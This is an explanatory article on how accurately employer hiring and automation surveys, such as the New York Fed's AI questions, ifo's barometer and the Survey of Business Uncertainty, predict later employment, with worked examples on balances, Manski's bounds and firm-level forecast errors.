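# How Well Employer Surveys Predict Job Changes from Automation

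## What the surveys ask and how a forecast is scored

Employer surveys ask firms whether they expect to hire, cut staff or adopt a new technology over the coming months or years. Central banks, research institutes and trade associations run them, largely because official statistics arrive late. In Germany, the count of employees with social insurance comes out after three months and becomes reliable only after six, according to Wohlrabe's *The ifo Employment Barometer*. Journalists, companies and governments quote the survey answers as forecasts, including forecasts of how machines or software will affect jobs. Comparing these forecasts with what later happened is harder than it sounds.

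In August 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in and around New York about their use of AI. Of the service firms that used AI, 13% expected to lay off workers because of it within six months, according to the bank's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025).

One way to score this forecast is to check whether 13% of these firms had made such layoffs by February 2026. The total could be right even if the firms that cut jobs were not the ones that had expected to, so a stricter test would compare each firm's forecast with its own layoffs. To study unemployment, one would count the jobs lost instead of the share of firms. All of these tests require someone to decide which layoffs AI caused. The survey's timing is another obstacle, because the New York Fed asks its AI questions once a year, in August, about the previous six months. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform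 Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4% of service firms had AI layoffs, but that figure covers roughly February to August 2026, the half-year after the forecast period ended.

### Three questions that sound alike

Hiring-intention surveys cover expected changes in a firm's total staff for any reason, so a firm may answer "fewer" because it has lost a customer. The ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, asks firms whether their workforce will increase, remain roughly the same or decrease over the next three months, and collects about 9,000 answers a month. The New York Fed asks a similar question about the next six months. In August 2026, 27.0% of the service firms it surveyed expected more staff and 17.6% expected fewer (*Business Leaders Survey*, 2026).

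An automation-expectation survey asks what one technology will do to staff or tasks. The 13% is one such answer. An adoption plan is a firm's statement that it will use a technology within a stated period, and it contains no forecast about jobs. In August 2025, 40% of service firms in the New York Fed's survey were using AI and 44% expected to use it over the next six months.

A firm can give three consistent answers that appear to conflict. For example, a firm with 100 workers might plan to adopt AI, expect to have 110 workers in a year, and think it would have needed 115 without AI. It counts as an adopter, as an employer planning to grow, and as a case of AI reducing employment by five. People who quote only one of these answers will describe the firm quite differently depending on which they choose.

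Researchers can check forecasts of total staff and technology use against what happened. Payroll records show headcount, and AI use is also observable, though the result depends on the definition (the New York Fed leaves out firms that use AI only to search for information). No record shows the effect of AI on staff. Suppose the firm ends the year with 104 workers, six fewer than it forecast. Whether its AI forecast was right depends on how many workers it would have had without AI. If it would have had 109, AI did cut five posts, and weak sales explain the rest of the shortfall. If it would have had 104, AI had no effect on headcount. Nobody can observe the same firm in the same year without AI, and economists call this missing comparison a counterfactual.

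A layoff is easier to check than a hire that never took place, because it happens on a particular date. But checking that a layoff happened "because of AI" requires knowing whether it would have happened without AI. By 2026 the New York Fed was reporting on firms that had hired "fewer workers than they would have if not for AI use", but the number they would otherwise have hired cannot be observed. The New York Fed's *Current Employment; Diffusion Index for FRB* (2026) shows that more of the region's service firms reported cutting staff than adding it in every month from November 2025 to March 2026. Those totals include cuts made for any reason, so they neither confirm nor refute the 13%.

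The usual solution is to ask the firm afterwards what effect AI had. This scores one judgement by managers against another, and there is some evidence that such judgements can be far off. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, used a business-plan competition that was also an experiment, in which winners received about $50,000 each. He asked winners how many employees they would have had without the prize, and asked the comparison group how many they would have had with it. He could then check each group's guesses against the other group's actual average. The comparison group greatly overestimated how much winning would have enlarged their firms, and the winners also overestimated how much the prize had enlarged theirs. A cash prize is different from AI, so managers may not exaggerate AI's effect in the same way, but the study seems to suggest that people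 who know a business well can still misjudge what it would have looked like otherwise.

### A balance counts firms

Survey organisations usually summarise the answers as a balance, which is the share of firms expecting an increase minus the share expecting a decrease. For example, *Small Business Economic Trends* (Dunkelberg and Wade, 2026) reports that a net 12% of small US firms planned to increase employment in February 2026. The New York Fed calculates the same difference and calls it a diffusion index.

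A balance near zero can mean that few firms report a change, or that many do but the improvements and declines nearly cancel out. In August 2026 the New York Fed's index of current business activity among service firms was 0.5, with 29.3% of firms reporting that activity had improved over the month and 28.8% that it had worsened.

The more serious trouble is that firms differ in size. About two-thirds of the firms in the bank's surveys have 100 or fewer employees, while some have thousands, as the New York Fed's *Tracking the Economy in Real‑Time Through Regional Business Surveys* (2025) explains. Imagine ten firms:

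- Five firms with 20 workers each plan to add two workers, which makes 10 new jobs.
- Four firms with 20 workers each plan no change.
- One firm with 2,000 workers plans to cut 100.

Half the firms expect to add jobs and a tenth expect to cut them, so the balance is +40. If every firm does what it planned, total employment falls by 90 jobs, about 4%. The balance therefore gives the wrong direction even though every firm's own forecast was correct.

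The ifo Institute weights each answer by the size of the firm and then combines industries by their share of value added. Weighting the ten firms by headcount alone changes the balance from +40 to about −87, which corrects its sign. The balance is still a poor guide to the size of the job change, because the large firm would have given the same answer whether it planned to cut one worker or a thousand.

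### Errors, bias and the forecast to beat

Where a forecast is a number, scoring is simple in principle. The forecast error is the realised value minus the forecast value. Bias is the average error over many forecasts. A naive forecast is a benchmark that needs no survey, such as "no change" or "the last trend continues", and a survey earns its cost as a forecasting tool only if it beats one. Three invented firms show how these measures can disagree:

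| Firm | Forecast change in jobs | Realised change | Forecast error | Error of "no change" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +5 | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | −6 | −4 | −6 |
| C | +3 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

Two of the three firms predicted the direction of change correctly. On size, the three forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change, missing by an average of four jobs, ignoring sign, compared with 2.7. Their bias was −4, meaning that each firm ended up with four fewer jobs than it expected. Because the bias was consistent, a forecaster can subtract four from the next round of answers. Adjusting an answer by how far similar answers missed before is called recalibration, and it works only as long as the old bias persists. A bias of zero does not prove that forecasts are accurate, because a miss of +10 at one firm and −10 at another average to zero.

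Adoption plans also need a benchmark. The share of service firms in the New York Fed's survey that used AI rose from 25% in August 2024 to 40% in August 2025. Six months later, the share would be 40% if nothing changed and 47.5% if the trend continued in a straight line. The firms' own plans implied 44%. A rise after August 2025 would therefore not be enough to show that the plans helped predict adoption. They would have to be closer to the actual share than the trend forecast was.

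Timing should be scored separately. If a firm expects to cut ten jobs within six months but cuts them in the ninth, its forecast is entirely wrong when measured at six months and exactly right at twelve. The delay hardly matters when studying whether a technology replaces workers at all, but it counts as an error when studying how fast it does so.

### What a "yes" can tell at best

Many surveys ask employers for a yes or a no. The economist Charles Manski showed that if 20% of firms say they will cut staff and 35% do, this does not necessarily mean that employers forecast badly. His paper *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989, published in final form in 1990) examines how much a yes/no answer could reveal under the most favourable assumptions.

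The assumptions are that respondents are honest and have rational expectations, meaning that each knows the true chance of the event given what anyone in its position could know at the time. Each is also assumed to say yes if that chance is above one half and no if it is below. The last assumption is that no common shock hits them all, so good and bad luck average out across a large group.

Let *p* be the share of firms that say yes. Among them the chance of the event is at least 0.5 and at most 1, so their average chance, *a*, also lies between 0.5 and 1. Among the firms that say no, the average chance, *b*, lies between 0 and 0.5. With luck averaging out, the realised share for the whole group is

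realised share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The value is smallest when *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, which gives 0.5*p*. It is largest when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, which gives *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5(1 + *p*). The gap between the two is one half for any *p*.

Suppose 20 of 100 firms say yes. The number that then cut staff could be as low as 10, if half of the 20 do and none of the other 80 do, or as high as 60, if all 20 do and so do half of the 80. A survey in which 20% say yes is therefore compatible with anything from 10% to 60% of firms cutting staff, even if every respondent is honest and as well informed as possible. The range is this wide because firms say yes whenever they think cuts are more likely than not, however small the margin. If every firm sees a 51% chance of cutting staff, all of them say yes and about half of them do it.

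The range for the New York Fed's 13% is 6.5% to 56.5%. The 4% from August 2026 is below that range, but it covers a different half-year, so it can't be used as a test. The range also does not account for sampling error in the 13%. The service-firm survey had 206 respondents in August 2026. If the 2025 round was about as large, around 80 of the firms used AI and the 13% represents about eleven of them, which gives a sampling error of roughly seven percentage points either way.

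Manski tested the bound on surveys of people, with mixed results. Of young men who had left high school in 1972, 43% expected to be taking academic courses a year after the survey and 33% were, well within the 22% to 72% that the bound allows. But 17% expected to be taking vocational or technical courses and only 5% were, below the allowed range of 9% to 59%. American women surveyed in 1970 predicted whether they would have more children better than they predicted when. Of those who intended to have more, 66% had at least one by 1975, which is within the bound. Of those who intended to have the next child within two years, only 41% did, although the bound requires at least half. Of those who wanted another child but not within two years, 29% had one in that time.

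For employers, the weakest assumption is probably that no common shock will hit them. Suppose each of 100 firms would cut staff in a recession and sees a 30% chance of one, so all of them say they don't expect to cut staff. If each firm faced a separate 30% risk, about 30 would cut. But they face the same recession, so either all of them cut or none do, and neither result shows that any firm reasoned badly. A new AI system that reaches every firm at the same time could have a similar effect.

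The one-half threshold is also an assumption, and it fits respondents who mind a wrong yes exactly as much as a wrong no. If executives instead say yes to anything with a chance above one in five, and 20% say yes, the range becomes 4% to 36%. Words such as "plan", "expect" and "might" could easily move the threshold, and the published percentage does not show which threshold respondents used.

### Asking for the chance itself

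Under Manski's assumptions, a simple remedy is to ask each firm for its probability of cutting staff. The average answer then gives the expected share, with no range around it except for sampling error. Suppose that in one group of 100 firms, 20 see a 60% chance of cutting staff and 80 see a 10% chance, for an average of 20%. In a second group of 100, 20 firms see a 90% chance and 80 see a 40% chance, for an average of 50%. A yes/no question would get 20% yes in both groups.

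The idea of asking for probabilities is older than Manski's proof. Household buying surveys had an unimpressive forecasting record, and Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, suspected that the cause was asking people whether they "plan", "intend" or "expect" to buy. He made an early case for asking how probable a purchase was instead. Business executives can evidently answer such questions, although survey designers long doubted that respondents could. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) describes a monthly US survey in which executives give five possible outcomes for their own firm and a probability for each.

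Even when respondents give probabilities, a shock common to many firms can push the realised share far from the average answer. An executive who puts a 30% chance on AI reducing the firm's staff has given a more informative answer than a plain no, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is how many people the firm would have employed without AI.

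## Hiring plans compared with national and industry employment

General hiring plans are the easiest employer forecasts to check because governments already count total employment. Economists have compared hiring plans with actual employment since the 1950s, and have found that the plans range from poor predictors in Canada to modestly useful ones in most of Europe. None of the surveys they used includes questions about machines or software.

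### Canada's establishment forecasts

In 1945 the Canadian government adopted a programme to stabilise the economy. It needed early information about employment for this, so its Department of Labour set up the Employment Forecast Survey that year. The department assumed that factory managers could forecast employment at their factories fairly reliably. Hartle (1958), who worked for the department at the time, examined its predictions in *Predictions Derived from the Employment Forecast Survey*. The paper covers the predictions made from 1946 until 1957, when the department abandoned the original method.

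The survey had a fixed sample of about 700 establishments, meaning single workplaces such as factories. Every quarter, each one reported its employment in the previous three months and forecast its employment three and six months ahead. The department used the percentage changes in the sample to project the official employment index for each industry, which appeared two to three months late.

This method's predictions can contain both forecast error and sampling error. Suppose the official employment index for an industry is 100 and the sampled establishments forecast a 3% rise, so the department predicts 103. Employment in the sample then rises by only 1%, while employment in the whole industry falls by 1%, to 99. The prediction is four points too high. Two of those points are forecast error, because the establishments misjudged their own employment, and the other two are sampling error,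 because employment changed differently in the sample than in the whole industry. The two errors can be separated because the same establishments later report their actual employment.

A bigger sample reduces only the sampling error. Hartle estimated how much the predictions would have improved with no sampling error, but he warned that his estimates overstated the achievable improvement. Eliminating that error would have required surveying all of the about 10,000 manufacturing establishments.

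Smaller establishments had larger forecast errors. The average three-month error, ignoring sign, was 21.9% for establishments with 50 to 99 employees, 7.8% for those with 100 to 199, 2.6% for those with 200 to 499, and 2.1% for those with 500 or more.

Recalibration would not have fixed the predictions, because Hartle found no industry in which the errors kept the same sign over time. The overestimates and underestimates often cancelled almost completely, so a fixed correction would probably have made some predictions much worse.

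The predictions also lagged behind the actual changes. In a comment on a later paper by the economist Robert Ferber, Hartle traced the lag to the large number of establishments, about half, that forecast no change. For example, if half the workforce is in establishments that forecast no change and the other half is in establishments that correctly forecast a 4% cut, the combined forecast is a 2% cut, even if every establishment is about to cut 4%. He tried leaving out the establishments that always forecast no change, but the smaller sample usually increased sampling error more than it reduced forecast error. After interviewing about fifty respondents, he concluded that firms rarely forecast employment for their own use and did so mainly to answer the survey.

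Hartle got better results in one experiment by counting the share of establishments that expected to have more staff than a year earlier, ignoring the size of the forecast changes. This shortened the lag in nearly every case and removed it in some.

### Illinois employers, 1952 to 1955

Illinois ran a similar survey as part of a US federal programme. From 1946 the state's labour department asked employers each month how many people they employed and how many they expected to employ two and four months later. *The Railroad Shippers' Forecasts and the Illinois Employers' Labor Force Anticipations* (Ferber, 1960) scored the answers of a few dozen mostly large firms in the Chicago area from July 1952 to December 1955.

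His test was easier than the Canadian one because he compared the firms' forecasts with their own actual employment, which avoided sampling error, and because large firms had the smallest errors in Canada.

The question asked employers to assume that "an adequate supply of labor will be available" and forecast their total employment on a given date. If an employer wanted 500 workers but could find only 450, its forecast would be 50 too high even though it had judged its own needs correctly. Ferber thought the condition made little difference in these years, when labour was mostly available, and he excluded errors clearly caused by strikes.

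The table shows the average error in each industry, ignoring sign, as a percentage of employment.

| Industry | Employers, two months | Naive forecast, two months | Employers, four months | Naive forecast, four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food, except meat packing | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Meat packing | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 13.6 |
| Iron and steel | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Fabricated metals | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
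| Non-electrical machinery | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Transportation equipment | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 19.9 |
| Automobiles and parts | 4.2 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 9.2 |

Employers' two-month forecasts were more accurate than the naive forecast in five of the seven industries. They were clearly less accurate in automobiles and very slightly less accurate in food. Employers' four-month forecasts were more accurate than the naive forecast in all seven.

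In some of the industries where employers beat the naive forecast, they still predicted little of the change in employment. In six of the industries, the naive forecast was that employment would stay at its latest level, so its error equals the change in employment. Iron and steel employment changed by an average of 2.1% in two months, and the employers' forecasts were off by 1.9%, so they predicted very little of the change. Their error was low mainly because steel employment was steady.

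Employers' forecasts beat the benchmark by the widest margin in transportation equipment, but Ferber used a different benchmark there. Because employment in that industry was strongly seasonal, he took the latest level and applied the previous year's change over the same months, which turned out to be a poor forecast. He made no seasonal adjustment for the other industries, although meat packing, for example, had a marked seasonal pattern. Part of the employers' advantage may therefore come from knowing their own busy months.

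Employers' forecast errors were larger at four months than at two in every industry. The naive forecast's errors grew faster in every industry except machinery. Ferber found that employers usually gave the same number for both periods, so the slower growth in their errors doesn't show that they could predict four months ahead. It is more likely that some of the changes they expected within two months took closer to four.

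Employers also tended to forecast too many workers. The average two-month error (actual minus forecast employment) was negative in all seven industries, ranging from −0.5% in iron and steel to −3.3% in automobiles. Automobile firms overestimated 90% of the time, though in several other industries overestimates and underestimates were about equally common. Errors were larger when activity was falling than when it was rising, which Ferber took as support for his earlier hypothesis of "permanent optimism". Hartle found the same optimism in the Canadian six-month forecasts for 1952 to 1956, but not in the three-month ones.

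### From headcounts to balances

Germany's ifo Employment Barometer is more like Hartle's successful experiment because it uses only the direction of change each firm expects. In *Qualitative Business Surveys and the Assessment of Employment* (2005), Klaus Abberger compared these expectations with actual employment in three ways. He smoothed both series to date their turning points, used error correction models to see which series moved first, and used probit models to estimate the level of the balance that separates rising from falling employment. All three methods indicated that expectations moved ahead of employment. According to Lehmann and Weyh's summary in *Forecasting employment in Europe* (2014), the lead was two to four months.

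The barometer leads employment only briefly, and its correlation with employment weakens as the gap in time grows. Wohlrabe reports that its correlation with the annual growth of insured employment is 0.82 in the same month and 0.58 six months later. In manufacturing, the correlation drops from 0.55 to about zero. Even the 0.82 is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears, because annual growth covers the previous twelve months. The high correlation may largely show that firms plan to hire when employment has already been rising.

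Lehmann and Weyh cite two Swiss studies with similar results. Siliverstovs (2013) found that the KOF Swiss Economic Institute's employment barometer helped predict employment in the current and next quarters, and Graff, Mannino and Siegenthaler (2012) found the same.

### Fifteen European countries, 1998 to 2012

Lehmann and Weyh ran the broadest of these tests. They used a survey, coordinated by the European Commission, in which firms in every country answer the same question: "How do you expect your firm's employment to change over the next 3 months?" They combined the balances for industry, construction and retail trade into one figure per country, but had to leave out services because the data did not go back far enough.

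Their model forecasts employment growth, *y*, from its own past and from the survey balance, *x*. For a forecast *h* quarters ahead, made in quarter *t*, it has the form

*y*(*t* + *h*) = α + β₁*y*(*t* − 1) + … + γ₁*x*(*t*) + …

where the dots stand for further past quarters, up to four of each series. The naive forecast is the same kind of equation without the survey terms. It is a harder benchmark than Ferber's, because it can pick up the recent pace of growth as well as the latest level.

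The researchers estimated both equations on data from 1998 to 2004 and used them to make forecasts. They then added data one quarter at a time until the end of 2012, estimating the equations and forecasting again after each addition. This gave 32 forecasts for each country and horizon. They scored the forecasts by root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, and divided the survey model's error by the benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means that the survey improved the forecasts.

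The table shows how many countries have a ratio below 1 and the median country's ratio. "Surveyed sectors" excludes farming, fishing and services such as finance and public administration.

| Quarters ahead | Surveyed sectors: countries where the survey helped | Median ratio | Total employment: countries where the survey helped | Median ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 of 15 | 0.938 | 11 of 15 | 0.977 |
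| 2 | 9 of 15 | 0.974 | 9 of 15 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 8 of 15 | 0.978 | 5 of 15 | 1.022 |
| 4 | 9 of 15 | 0.982 | 5 of 15 | 1.042 |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, the period the survey question covers, the survey reduced the error in the surveyed sectors by about 6% in the median country. Germany had the largest reduction, 20%, which took the typical error in quarterly growth from 0.32 to 0.26 percentage points. At four quarters the median reduction was under 2%, and for total employment the survey made the median forecast worse. A few countries were exceptions, including France, where the survey still reduced the error by about 9% a year ahead.

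Some of the one-quarter gain probably comes from timeliness. The equation includes the survey balance for quarter *t* but employment only up to the quarter before. This matches the delay in official statistics, so the gain is real for anyone forecasting at that moment. But part of it may come from employers knowing about the current quarter, which is less impressive than knowing about the next one.

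Lehmann and Weyh name Bulgaria, Hungary and Slovakia as the countries where the survey failed. In the surveyed sectors, the error in forecasting one quarter ahead was higher with the survey than without it, by 21% in Bulgaria, 15% in Hungary and only 0.1% in Slovakia. Their possible explanations include firms that don't respond, employers in transition economies who have less experience of forecasting, and vacancies that firms can't fill. They did not have the firm-level data to test these.

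The list of failures also depends on the method. An updated *Forecasting employment in Europe* (Lehmann and Weyh, 2015) extended the data to 2014 and estimated its main results from only the most recent 28 quarters at each step, instead of all the data so far. Slovakia was no longer on the list. Germany joined it for total employment, but passed again when the estimates used all the data so far. Switching between the two methods changed 28% of the one-quarter results across countries.

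In many countries, periods when the survey clearly improved the forecasts alternated with periods when it made little difference. An average gain of 6% therefore doesn't mean a gain of about 6% every quarter.

The balances would have been misleading without the model. From 1998 to 2012 the Swedish balance averaged −11, which suggests steady decline, yet employment in the surveyed sectors grew by about half a percent a year. Germany's balance averaged −12 while total employment grew. Abberger addresses this problem by looking for the balance that separates growth from decline, which need not be zero. In Lehmann and Weyh's equation, the constant α and the weights on the balance serve the same purpose. The survey worked as a forecasting tool only after this recalibration, which people who quote a raw balance in a headline usually skip.

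### ManpowerGroup, NFIB and the years since 2020

The best-known hiring survey has been tested less rigorously. For more than 60 years, the staffing company ManpowerGroup has asked employers how they expect total employment at their location to change over the next three months, according to its *Employment Outlook Survey*. Georgia CEO's *Global Hiring Outlook Holds Steady in Q3* (2026) reports that the survey's global balance for the third quarter of 2026 was 26%, based on responses from more than 40,500 employers in 42 countries.

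Independent evidence on the Manpower survey's accuracy comes mainly from US correlations. *Manpower Survey Hiring Index Improved for 1Q03* (Moeller, 2002) reported a correlation of 0.77 with the yearly change in payroll employment over 25 years, but only 0.51 over the latest ten. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relation with one series can account for about 59% of the variation in the other over the 25 years, and 26% over the latest ten. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Manpower Inc. Survey* (2011) reported a correlation of 0.66 with the quarterly change since 1976.

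None of this shows that the survey predicts hiring better than a naive forecast. Employment growth in one quarter tends to resemble growth in the quarter before, so a survey that only measured current conditions would also correlate with the next quarter's hiring.

The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), a US association of small firms, makes a stronger claim for its own survey. *Small Business Owners Predict the Unemployment Rate* (Dunkelberg, 2026) describes a model that uses answers from the first month of a quarter to predict that quarter's unemployment rate. Dunkelberg is the NFIB's chief economist, so this is not an independent test. His model combines current job openings with owners' views of business conditions and of whether it is a good time to expand, but it leaves out their hiring plans. It may well predict unemployment, but it would not show whether planned hires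 take place.

The formal tests by Ferber, Abberger, and Lehmann and Weyh all end before 2020, so they can't show how well hiring plans predicted employment through the pandemic or the spread of generative AI. Wohlrabe's account of the ifo barometer runs to 2021 and shows a large drop in the pandemic, comparable to the one in 2008 and 2009, but this describes the series rather than scoring it against a benchmark. An employer asked in January 2020 about the next three months had little chance of foreseeing the closures that followed.

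### Why this record does not carry over to technology

The European results are good evidence that employers have information about the next few months that past employment figures don't contain. Most of it probably concerns the business cycle, such as whether orders are coming in and whether the firm has started to fill vacancies. Predicting how a technology will affect employment over several years requires different knowledge, so employers' success with short-term forecasts is little evidence that they can make these longer ones.

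A survey could predict employment well and still miss a technology's effect entirely, because the effect may be smaller than the usual forecast error. A technology that reduced employment by 5% over ten years would cause a large change for a national economy, but spread evenly, that is about 0.125 percentage points a quarter. The typical one-quarter error for Germany's surveyed sectors was 0.26 points, about twice as much, and Germany had the largest improvement of the fifteen countries.

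The benchmark makes this worse because it is a naive forecast that extends past growth. If employment has been falling slowly for years, the benchmark already predicts further decline, and employers who expect the same decline add nothing to the score. They can beat the benchmark only when growth departs from its recent pattern, usually at a turn in the business cycle.

The answer options are also too coarse to capture slow change. A firm with 100 workers that loses five posts over ten years loses one every two years. The correct answer to a three-month question is therefore "remain unchanged" in seven quarters out of eight, so the balance would hardly move even if every answer were accurate.

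A sudden wave of job cuts would be easier to detect. If many large employers planned to replace staff with AI within three months, a size-weighted balance should fall. In most of the European countries, that would be a reason to forecast lower employment in the next quarter. But the balance would also fall if those employers were preparing for a recession.

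## Individual firms' forecasts compared with their own results

A national total cannot show whether the firms that expected to shrink were the ones that did. Suppose that, of ten firms of equal size, five forecast 4% more staff and five forecast 4% less, so their combined forecast is no change. Total employment would stay the same if every firm did what it forecast, but also if every firm did the opposite.

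Researchers can tell the two cases apart with a firm panel, which matches each firm's forecast with its own result. They usually plot actual growth against forecast growth and fit a straight line through the points. A slope of 1 means that a firm forecasting ten percentage points more growth than another grows, on average, ten points more. A slope of 0 means that the forecasts don't help predict which firms will grow. In the example, the slope is 1 if every firm does what it forecast and −1 if every firm does the opposite.

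Panels also produce many more results to score than national totals do. A panel of several hundred firms can produce thousands in five years.

### Five headcounts and five probabilities

The Survey of Business Uncertainty, the monthly US survey that asks executives for probabilities, follows the same firms over time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run it since 2014 with researchers from the University of Chicago and Stanford. By October 2019 it had data from 1,743 firms, but very few were less than five years old. Most respondents are chief financial officers or chief executives.

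Each firm gets the employment questions every two or three months. The executive enters the firm's current headcount and its headcount a year ago, then five possible headcounts for twelve months ahead, from lowest to highest. Finally, the executive assigns a probability to each of the five. The form suggests no figures.

The designers left the boxes empty because firms' answers in their trials varied with the ranges offered. In October 2013, Altig and colleagues gave some firms five ready-made ranges for sales growth, with "more than 5 percent" at the top. These firms' answers implied average growth of 1.9%, compared with 4.2% among firms that picked a worst, middle and best case from a long list. A month later the researchers widened the ranges. Among firms that were given ready-made ranges both times, average expected growth jumped from 1.7% to 5.1%. Their prospects are very unlikely to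 have tripled in a month, so the wider ranges must have raised their answers.

An invented firm with 100 workers shows how one employment answer becomes a forecast. Its answers are close to the average of about 7,000 real ones.

| Possible headcount in a year | Probability | Growth | Probability × growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 10% | −10.5% | −1.05 |
| 95 | 20% | −5.1% | −1.03 |
| 101 | 40% | +1.0% | +0.40 |
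| 107 | 20% | +6.8% | +1.35 |
| 112 | 10% | +11.3% | +1.13 |

Growth here is the change in headcount divided by the average of the old and new headcounts:

growth = 2 × (future − current) / (future + current).

The advantage of this measure is that rises and falls are symmetrical. Going from 100 workers to 110 is +9.5%, and going back to 100 is −9.5%.

The last column adds up to +0.8%, which is the firm's mean forecast. The standard deviation of the five answers is 6.2 percentage points. It measures how widely the answers spread around the mean, and therefore how unsure the executive is.

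Twelve months later, the firm reports its headcount again. If it has 94 workers, its realised growth is −6.2% and its forecast error is −7.0 percentage points. If it doesn't answer that month, the researchers use a report from 10 to 14 months after the forecast and convert the growth to an annual rate.

### How well the forecasts matched the results

Altig and colleagues scored 3,692 employment forecasts and 3,037 sales forecasts from October 2014 onwards. The table shows the slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

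| Comparison | Employment | Sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasts together | 0.73 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.08) |
| The same firm at different times | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.12) |
| Each firm's average forecast and average growth | 0.88 (0.15) | 1.00 (0.23) |

Firms that expected to shrink were more likely to do so. On average, a firm that forecast ten points more employment growth than another grew about seven points more.

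The second row is perhaps the most informative because it controls for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms at once. In the first row, a manager at a fast-growing firm could score well just by knowing that the firm usually grows fast. The employment slope hardly falls in the second row, so managers evidently also know something about when their own firm's prospects have changed.

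Individual forecasts were still imprecise, accounting for only 11% of the variation in employment growth and about 3% of the variation in sales growth. Even recalibrated employment forecasts would have a root mean squared error only about 6% lower than assuming that every firm grows at the average rate. For sales, the error would be about 1% lower.

A harder test is whether managers' forecasts improve on predictions made from data about their firms. In *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, Barrero (2019) used the same survey to predict employment growth from each firm's recent growth in sales and staff, its investment, size, age, industry and region. Adding the manager's forecast explained about seven percentage points more of the variation. This is good evidence that hiring plans contain information that isn't in those data.

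About half of the employment forecasts could not be scored, either because they were too recent or because the firm had stopped answering. Firms that close do not usually report a headcount of zero a year later, so the worst results are probably missing. Optimistic and pessimistic firms were about equally likely to keep answering, so dropouts are less likely to distort the slopes much.

### Why the sales slope is both 0.59 and 0.87

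A sales slope of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.08, is clearly below 1. Taken at face value, it means that managers exaggerate how much their firm's growth will differ from other firms'. But errors in recording the forecasts would also lower the slope. If an executive expects 3% growth but types 30%, and the firm then grows by 3%, the data pair a very high forecast with ordinary growth, which flattens the fitted line.

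To correct for this, Altig and colleagues used the middle one of the five sales outcomes as a second measure of the same expectation. They used instrumental variables to estimate the slope from only the part of the mean forecast that moves with this second measure. The slope rose from 0.59 to 0.87, with a standard error of 0.13, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 1. A rise of this size is what one would see if about a third of the variation in the recorded forecasts were noise. The correction would miss a mistake that affects both measures, since the same executive enters them on the same form.

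The slope of 0.87 is better for judging managers, and it gives little reason to think that their underlying expectations are biased. But a forecaster should use 0.59, because only the recorded answers are available and they include noise. If a firm's sales growth forecast is ten points above the average forecast, the best guess is that its sales growth will be about six points above average. For employment, the figure is about seven points.

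### Managers are too certain and read too much into recent sales

Managers' sales forecasts were about right on average but much less accurate than the managers thought. Barrero calculated that if each firm's five outcomes and probabilities had been correct, the average miss, ignoring sign, would have been 3.5 percentage points. The actual average was 18.3 points.

Managers also underestimated the chance of ordinary misses of 10 to 20 points, so a few freak events do not explain the gap. Barrero's data run from late 2014 to mid-2019, when the US economy was fairly calm, so a recession does not explain it either. Managers were overconfident in every sector and at every size of firm, most of all at the smallest firms.

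The problem looks smaller for employment, but it is still large. By a rough calculation from the averages that Altig and colleagues report, firms' forecasts typically missed by about 15 percentage points, while their own probability distributions implied misses of about 9 (both figures are root mean squares). The executive in the example above saw no chance of losing more than ten of 100 workers, but about one in ten firms in the survey lost 13% or more of its staff in a year.

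Firms' stated uncertainty is still useful, because firms that gave wider ranges made larger forecast errors. Barrero found that managers understated their uncertainty about sales by roughly the same amount whether their ranges were narrow or wide. A forecaster could therefore keep the ranking of firms from most to least certain and widen every firm's range by a similar amount.

Managers also expected recent sales growth to last longer than it did, which economists call over-extrapolation. For each extra percentage point of sales growth in the current quarter, the forecast for the next four quarters was about 0.2 points higher relative to actual growth. Managers of shrinking firms tended to be too pessimistic.

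Part of this pattern could come from measurement error. If a firm overstates its sales this quarter, its current growth looks too high and its later growth too low, which resembles over-extrapolation. Barrero found the same pattern with other measures of past performance, such as the manager's own report of sales growth over the past year, so measurement error probably doesn't explain all of it. Altig and colleagues found that firms that had just raised their sales forecasts tended to fall short of them, but these revisions explained less than 1% of the variation in the errors. Correcting for over-extrapolation would therefore make any one firm's forecast only slightly better.

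Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) offer a theory of why overconfidence and overreaction occur together, based on the idea that people give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely. In their model, people overreact more when the news is a weak signal and when they are forecasting further ahead. Early reports about a new technology are often weak signals about effects that are years away, so if the theory is right, managers could overreact to them more than to quarterly sales.

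### A test against official records

In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the same firm reports both the forecast and the result. The US Census Bureau could use separate records for the results. In 2016 it asked manufacturing plants to give five possible 2017 outcomes, and the probability of each, for shipments, employment, investment and materials. The law required plants to answer, and about 35,000 gave usable responses. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020) compares the shipments forecasts with what the plants later reported in the bureau's regular manufacturing census.

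The forecasts alone accounted for nearly twice as much of the variation in shipments growth as the plants' past growth and other characteristics combined. Some of this advantage came from timing, because the researchers measured growth from 2015 to 2017 and managers answered between April and October 2016, when they had already seen part of that period.

Plants had reported their 2015 shipments and employment in another survey, so the researchers could also check how carefully each plant had filled in the form. When they gave more weight to plants whose two sets of figures agreed, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from 1. This supports the view that noise explains much of the low sales slope in the Atlanta Fed's survey. The plants' ranges were again too narrow.

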